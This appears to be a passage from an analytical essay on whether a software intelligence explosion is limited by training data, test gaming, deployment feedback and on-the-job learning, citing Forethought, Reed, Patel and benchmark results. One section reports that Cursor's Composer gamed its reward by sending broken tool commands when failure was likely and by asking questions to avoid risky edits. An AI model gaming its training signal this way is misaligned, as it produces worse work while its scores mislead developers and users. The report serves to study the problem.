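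The other difficulty comes from what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best training data a company can get from human experts or from things people have made. So far, developers have improved their data by moving it towards this ceiling. They filter out bad web pages, pay experts for demonstrations, and have models rebuild real software. Once a model is better than the best experts, it can't learn to improve further from their work, so AI has to create better examples from scratch.

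An AI company can produce training data well above its current model's usual standard by spending much more computing on each example. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 20% of its attempts. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a verifier can pick out the correct solutions, the company can get good examples by running the model ten times on each problem. It can then train the next model on them, and that model may solve such problems on its first attempt.

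This works only where someone can recognise a good answer. Forethought thinks that will usually be possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already write training tasks that they couldn't do themselves. Checking whether code is faster only requires timing it, but checking a proposal about which research to pursue next year might mean waiting for next year's results.

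### Does the handicap stay the same?

Forethought would be surprised if the two effects together made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It reached this view by judgement rather than calculation, because there are many promising ways to deal with the paradigm tax and because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Forethought adds that training data have already come close to the human-quality ceiling in many areas. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect.

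Forethought also argues that a delay wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. Suppose that, without data problems, AI would take 4 months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make every step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

This is correct if the handicap is the same at every step, but it might not be. Suppose each step would take a fraction q of the time of the step before, and the handicap grows by a factor of g from one step to the next. Each step then takes q × g times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if:

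q × g < 1

In Forethought's example, q is one quarter, so the handicap would have to quadruple between steps to stop the acceleration, which seems unlikely. But if each step takes 80% as long as the last, the handicap only has to grow by 25% between steps. The table assumes that the first step takes 12 months without a handicap. It shows how long each step takes with no handicap, with a constant handicap of 50%, and with a handicap that makes the first step 50% longer and then grows by a factor of 1.3 per step.

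| Step | No handicap | Constant handicap | Growing handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| Second | 9.6 months | 14.4 months | 18.7 months |
| Third | 7.7 months | 11.5 months | 19.5 months |
| Fourth | 6.1 months | 9.2 months | 20.2 months |

The handicap could grow because each new method takes AI further from anything people have written. The first replacement for the transformer might share enough ideas with it for the old tutorials to still help, but the fifth might share almost none. Checking could also get harder if better models take on questions whose answers take longer to appear.

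The handicap may well shrink too, because by the fifth new method AI systems would have practised writing their own training material four times. Forethought expects them eventually to learn new methods better than people do, since thousands of copies can practise in parallel and gain experience faster than any person could. In the essay's summary, the paradigm tax is roughly the same for every new method, but a later passage says it disappears once models can learn well without human explanations. On the second account, the later steps would speed up even more.

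Forethought also considers a version in which the ceiling makes acceleration stronger. If data become gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling, that difficulty is already slowing progress. It would stop growing once AI passed the ceiling, so progress could then speed up more than today's trend suggests. Forethought thinks this version is less likely, because taking knowledge from people is a very different task from creating it.

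Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and they have to update it as the field changes. One reader of the essay raised the more basic doubt that AI might need to learn as efficiently as people do before it could keep such a sense up to date. If so, AI couldn't become an efficient learner by first accelerating its own research. Anthropic's results don't rule this out, since its researchers still choose the research direction.

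All of this assumes that progress would accelerate if there were no data problems. Forethought says a shortage of computing power could very plausibly prevent that acceleration, but treats it as a separate question.

### Tests that reward the wrong thing

In the loop, a company keeps the changes that raise its scores. Reed thinks a closed loop would therefore produce systems that are excellent at the company's tests and disappointing elsewhere. His essay's title, *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

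Reed's main evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must fix a reported bug in a real codebase. He cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that had passed automatic grading. A fix can pass every test and still be hard to read, clash with the rest of the project or break something that the tests don't cover.

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would accept 30% of its solutions. A change to its training raises the pass rate to 70%, but maintainers would still accept only 30%. An automatic loop would keep the change and train the next model on the extra passing solutions, moving that model further from what maintainers want.

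The maintainers' verdicts, though, show only that the scores were too high at one point in time. If maintainers always accept half of the solutions that pass, a model that doubles its score also doubles its useful work, so the loop is still making progress. Reed's argument holds only if the share of passing solutions that maintainers accept falls as scores rise.

Fresh tests solve only part of the problem. If a researcher tries a thousand changes against the same test, some will score well by luck, and a new set of similar questions would expose them. But a model that had learned to write code that passes tests without satisfying maintainers would do well on the new questions too.

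In programming and AI research, a company can judge a model by more than test results. Its own engineers decide whether to merge the model's code, and the code then has to work. Anthropic says that more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 came from Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed. Merging is an imperfect measure, since overworked reviewers might accept worse code, but failures in use leave a record that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. When Anthropic checked the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website, it found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release and missed the rest.

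Reed doubts that such records cover even AI research. He told Transformer that the research involves many skills people learn through experience, including coordinating dozens of projects, running computing clusters the size of small cities and making chips. A software intelligence explosion wouldn't require chipmaking, since by definition it relies on better software. But it would require coordinating research, and a company has few examples of that to learn from. It may run thousands of small experiments a month, but it makes only a few decisions a year about its overall direction, and each can take months to prove right or wrong.

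His objection is strongest for skills outside AI research. He asks how one version of Claude could know that its new algorithm had made the next version better at becoming president if all it had was a test of becoming president. He compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans his strategy for weeks beforehand, but the plan is useless within about five minutes because the other players don't behave as he imagined. An AI's plans could fail in the same way if it had practised only against its own idea of the world.

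Forethought replies that AI companies don't have to keep the loop completely closed. They could develop a learning method on one set of computer tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software and old government IT systems, and on a few real jobs. If it did badly, they would change it and test it again.

Checking a small number of real tasks can reveal that a test is badly misleading. Suppose a model passes 80% of a company's automatic tests but succeeds at only 40% of real tasks. If the company checks 50 real tasks, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 7 percentage points, so the company would almost certainly notice the 40-point gap.

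Small improvements are much harder to detect. To tell whether a new version succeeds 42% of the time instead of 40%, the company would need about 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.02², or 9,600 real tasks for each version. This is feasible in AI research. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August. A company comparing two versions of a model at running a business for ten years couldn't collect 9,600 results for each. It would have to rely on substitutes for most of its decisions and use the few real results to check whether the substitutes were badly wrong.

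## Learning from deployment, and whether a better learner needs less data

An AI company can't find out how an accountant closes a firm's books, or what a shop's customers will buy, by running more experiments in its own data centre. To get that information, it can pay experts to demonstrate their work, build practice tasks from existing software, learn from its customers, or record people doing their jobs.

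### How information about ordinary work reaches a model

OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, in an effort called Project Mercury, according to Forethought. These demonstrations can record the order in which a banker entered the formulas and which mistakes they fixed. This works for any skill that an expert already has, but the company has to pay again for each new skill.

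Mechanize, whose engineers spend about a week on each training task, builds practice environments from real software. For example, a model might have to recreate an existing program. The original program then serves as the verifier, because a computer can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

Federico Cassano, a researcher at the programming-tool company Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the practice environment should resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because models can sometimes detect a fake one. Imitating the user is much harder than imitating the computer.

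Cursor therefore also trains its model, Composer, on the reactions of real users, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with it, and converts their reactions into scores. It then adjusts the model's weights to raise those scores, tests whether anything has got worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

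In a trial with real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Detecting such small gains takes a lot of data. If half of edits had stayed before the training, a 2.28% increase would raise the share to about 51.1%, and Cursor would need roughly 31,000 edits from each version to detect the difference reliably. A popular programming tool can collect that many quickly, but most businesses can't.

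Composer also learned ways to score better without writing better code. Cursor originally threw out any example in which the model sent a broken command to a tool. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt would score −0.6 on average, while a broken command would score 0. Composer learned to send broken commands when it was likely to fail, until Cursor started counting them as failures. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written.

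Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. But users can only complain about problems they notice. If an edit contains a hidden bug, the user may keep it, and training will then reward the model for a bad edit.

A later version, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, close to the 64.8% of Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. In a cost comparison, Composer averaged $0.44 per task, while Claude averaged $4.14. Composer had other specialised training too, so we can't tell from these figures how much the live feedback helped.

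For physical work, developers record people as they use hand-held grippers or operate robots. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, says developers have to visit a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry. He points out that a person can learn to operate the same robots by remote control with very little training. He thinks robotics is short of data mainly because its learning methods are poor.

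Robots can also produce data while they work. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 parts a day would fail about 40 times, and each failure could become a training example if the factory agreed to share the data.

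Companies usually refuse to share their data. Forethought says AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Even if a customer agrees to allow training, privacy law may limit what the AI company can do. In the EU, for example, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast website objected that an AI with access to someone's email would also see messages from people who had expected them to stay private.

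### Would a learning method work outside the data centre?

If AI systems kept needing as much data as they do now, collecting enough for every job would take years. Under Forethought's plan, AI would first invent a more efficient learning method. It would develop this method mostly on computer tasks, so the method might not work for other jobs.

Forethought's answer relies on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network that AlphaZero has trained on chess can't play Go, but the same self-play method can train another network to play Go very well. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it turned out to work for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, a physicist without medical training can't treat patients, but could have studied medicine with the same brain and become a doctor. The human ability to learn evolved among people who hunted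 on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

AlphaZero and the transformer show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will need little data there. AlphaZero played 44 million games to master chess, and transformers need huge numbers of examples in every field. Human learning is better evidence for Forethought's case, because people can learn unfamiliar skills from relatively few examples.

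Reed replies that human learning evolved through testing on a varied set of real problems. He doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning methods was better without such problems. The no-free-lunch theorem supports this objection to some extent, since every learning method favours some patterns over others. A method developed on mathematics and code might work best when rules are exact and feedback is immediate, which isn't the case in sales.

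Forethought replies that evolution never selected hunters for skill at algebra, whereas AI companies can deliberately test for transfer, including on a few real jobs. This would answer Reed's objection if a few jobs were enough to reveal a method's weaknesses. If each industry exposed a different weakness, companies would have to test the method in many industries.

It is also uncertain whether AI will become as sample-efficient as people. Forethought expects it to, but says nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. Reed cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the apparent progress in training efficiency to better data. If training from scratch stays inefficient, Forethought thinks AI could learn from information supplied while it runs, generate its own practice material from a few real examples, or find an entirely new approach.

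### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give AI 300 years of experience. The calculation is roughly right:

1,000 × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years

This could be enough even for a learner much less efficient than a person. If someone takes two years to become good at a job, the recordings contain about 167 times as much experience as that person needed. A method that needed 100 times as much data as a person could therefore still learn the job, but one that needed 1,000 times as much would require 2,000 years of recordings.

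The recordings would include many rare events. Something that happens to each worker about once in 20 years would appear around 17 times. But no recording would show a whole five-year project, and four months could miss an accountant's busiest season. The recordings would also all cover the same four months, so if the economy was growing then, they wouldn't show how the job changes in a recession. Old company records could fill some of these gaps.

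If the economy has 1,000 kinds of job, the plan needs a million people to take part. Forethought accepts that it would take longer to learn skills that only one person in a company has. The AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

### Facts that only a market can supply

Even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn from data that don't exist. Reed doubts, for example, that any AI company has much data on which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most. He thinks the same is true of most tasks that would make AI powerful.

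Some of this information already exists, and an AI company could buy it. But Reed argues that other facts come into existence only when people act in a market. He links this to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among many people and that prices help bring it together. Reed, who says he isn't sure he fully understands Hayek's point, argues that millions of people reveal what they want through their choices, and that no simulator can include choices they haven't made yet.

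Suppose a company wants to know whether to charge $10 or $12 for a new product. If 10% of customers would buy at the lower price and 8% at the higher one, the company would have to offer each price to about 3,300 people to detect the difference reliably. A cleverer seller could start with a better guess based on similar products, but couldn't remove the luck in which customers see each price. Competitors might also change their own prices in response, which would make the results out of date.

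This is a strong argument against the idea that an AI could know how to run any business before it is deployed. It is weaker as an argument that AI will be slow to take over existing jobs, because human managers don't know what customers will choose either. They guess, put the product on sale and adjust. An AI could do the same job by learning how managers respond to sales figures, without knowing the figures in advance.

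### Would companies share their data?

Many companies have an advantage because they know things their competitors don't. If they give this information to an AI company, the resulting model might help those competitors. Forethought thinks companies will often share anyway, because the information could be worth far more to the whole economy than to its owner.

Suppose ten law firms each earn an extra $10 million from their private archives, and a model trained on all ten would be worth $300 million. An AI company could pay each firm $20 million, and everyone would gain. But if it needed every archive and each firm held out for $40 million, the total would be $400 million and there would be no deal. If any one archive were enough, each firm would have a reason to sell before another did. So the outcome depends partly on how similar the firms' archives are.

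Forethought puts more weight on an exclusive arrangement, in which the AI company trains a version of its model on one customer's data and lets only that customer use it. The customer keeps its advantage, but the AI learns more slowly than if it could combine data from many companies.

Even this might not happen, because executives may not trust the AI company, employees may resist being replaced, and some companies are slow to adopt any new technology. Mestre's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to establish trust, since he had no way to check whether the company had trained on his research. Forethought also mentions legal barriers to using customer data, though it doubts they would matter much.

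Competition would put pressure on companies that refused to use AI. If one insurer cut its costs by using it, the others would have to follow or lose customers. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. This guess isn't calculated from a model, and it assumes that the explosion has already produced a very efficient learner.

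Reed thinks that organisations with valuable data have more power than they realise and should use it, as he says Ukraine is already doing. He also suggests that AI companies might take over industries themselves, one at a time. They would then own the data, but they would first have to build or buy the businesses.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly an AI system can learn from its own actions. It is a set of simple video games that people can solve. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to try things and watch what happens.

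The score depends on how many actions the player needs. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), if a good human player completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores:

(h / a)²

A cap limits the credit an AI gets for using fewer actions than the human. The ratio of human to AI actions is squared, so an AI that takes 100 actions on a level that a person completes in 10 scores only 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this squaring heavily penalizes aimless exploration. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, an AI that finished only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as a person on each, would score 10% overall.

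The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Date | What the model kept between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Its visible replies | 0.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Notes it chose to write | 62.7% |
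| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Its private reasoning, with summaries of long sessions | 99.9% |

OpenAI had found in July that memory made a large difference. The standard set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out much of the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record got too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones used for official scores.

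ARC Prize now reports both set-ups. The standard one tests models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other tests each model with the memory features its developer designed for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, which people have sometimes compared, come from different set-ups. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is a fairer measure of progress.

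With its full memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so AI no longer always needs far more experience than people to learn something new. But the better result cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

As Astra learned the game, it kept notes on each object's position, what each control did and which moves it planned to make next, using a shorthand it had invented for the game. In another test, where it could write programs, it built a maze solver, added rules for fighting guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The planet-predicting network had no way to check its predictions like this.

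The games are much simpler than most real work. Their rules never change, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A model can therefore learn what a key does by pressing it once, whereas the company choosing a price needed thousands of customers. ARC Prize warned before these results that a developer could improve its score by training a model on many similar games. Keeping the test games private makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

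### Knowledge that doesn't fit in notes

Astra learned the games without any change to its weights. Lee argues in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* that this kind of learning is too shallow for science. Once developers finish training a model, they fix its weights, and it loses much of its ability to learn new patterns. It can still store observations in files or in its context window, the text it can consider at once. Lee thinks a scientist also develops hunches from experience, and that these hunches can't be written down.

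Lee gives an example of such knowledge in a language model. He showed ChatGPT nine paragraphs from one of his unpublished essays, and it named him as the author but couldn't explain how it knew. It had learned his style from his published work during training. He doubts that a model could learn to recognise a new author equally well just by making notes.

Lee compares an AI agent to an office that hires a different temporary worker each week. Every Friday, the worker writes instructions for the next one. The new worker can read about decisions and deadlines but doesn't inherit the skills the previous worker gained by doing the job.

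Lee wrote this in May 2026, before Astra's results, which both support and weaken his argument. Astra did much worse when it had to rely on its own notes, so the notes evidently left out something important. But keeping its private reasoning solved most of the problem without any change to its weights. The rules of these games are easy to write down, so the test doesn't show whether this would work for a scientist's hunches.

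Most of the games also take people only a few minutes, whereas a job can last for decades. Lee says the leading models can process about a million tokens at once. One of Patel's readers estimated that a software engineer's career would come to about a trillion tokens. That seems high for text alone. Reading 250 words a minute for 80,000 working hours comes to about 1.6 billion tokens, though images and sounds would add many more. Even the lower figure is about 1,600 times what a model can process at once.

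Forethought expects AI to improve greatly at this kind of learning during a software intelligence explosion. It suggests that models could store their thoughts in the numerical form they use internally instead of translating them into words. If that worked, an agent could keep some of the knowledge that Lee says is missing from its notes.

### Pooling what the copies learn

Patel agrees with Lee that language models' inability to learn on the job is a serious weakness. In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that for users, teaching a model is much like teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions about what went wrong, and the next student has to play well after reading them.

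The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less worried, because a user can give a model hundreds of thousands of words of examples, build tools for it, and try again as often as necessary. When Patel complains that a coding agent undoes an improvement because it has forgotten the reason for it, Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason next to the code. That helps when the user can explain what the model needs to know, which is hard in cases like the saxophone example.

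Patel thinks solving this problem could cause very rapid progress even if AI never learned to improve its own software. Copies of one model could do different jobs, learn from them, and combine what they had learned. If 10,000 copies each worked for eight hours, they would gain about 40 working years of experience in a day. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". It would be much slower if companies insisted on the exclusive arrangements that Forethought expects, which would prevent the copies from sharing what they learned.

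In his later essay, Patel predicts that the benefits would shrink as the number of copies grew, since the millionth AI consultant would rarely see anything that the others had missed. If the error rate were proportional to n^(−0.3), where n is the number of copies, going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 would halve it, but halving it again would take 100,000 copies. Patel also expects learning on the job to improve gradually and competitors to copy each advance soon, so he doubts that one company would pull far ahead.

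In June 2025, Patel gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he gave the same odds for the end of 2028. He agreed with most of Patel's post but expected AI to become an excellent programmer first and then speed up AI research, which could bring on-the-job learning several years sooner.

Patel finds this implausible. He asks how an automated researcher that can't learn as well as a child could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. But a researcher can build a machine that has abilities the researcher lacks. A slow learner could test thousands of learning methods and keep the best, as long as the tests measured the right thing.

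Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the gap between people and AI is smaller than Patel suggests. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but it is improving at both. Greenblatt adds that a highly efficient learning method might need a lot of computing power, which would slow its spread.

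*AI 2027* describes a gradual change in which developers retrain their models on data from real jobs every week, and then every day. Cursor already retrains its Composer model this way more than once a day. But Composer learns what its users prefer on average, while Patel wants an AI video editor that understands his own audience after six months, as a human editor would.

Patel also sees evidence in how AI companies spend their money. He argues that they wouldn't need to pay for separate training in using a web browser or building a spreadsheet if they expected models to learn on the job soon. He acknowledges that they might do so anyway because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it at work. A company may also want to sell a model this year that can build spreadsheets.
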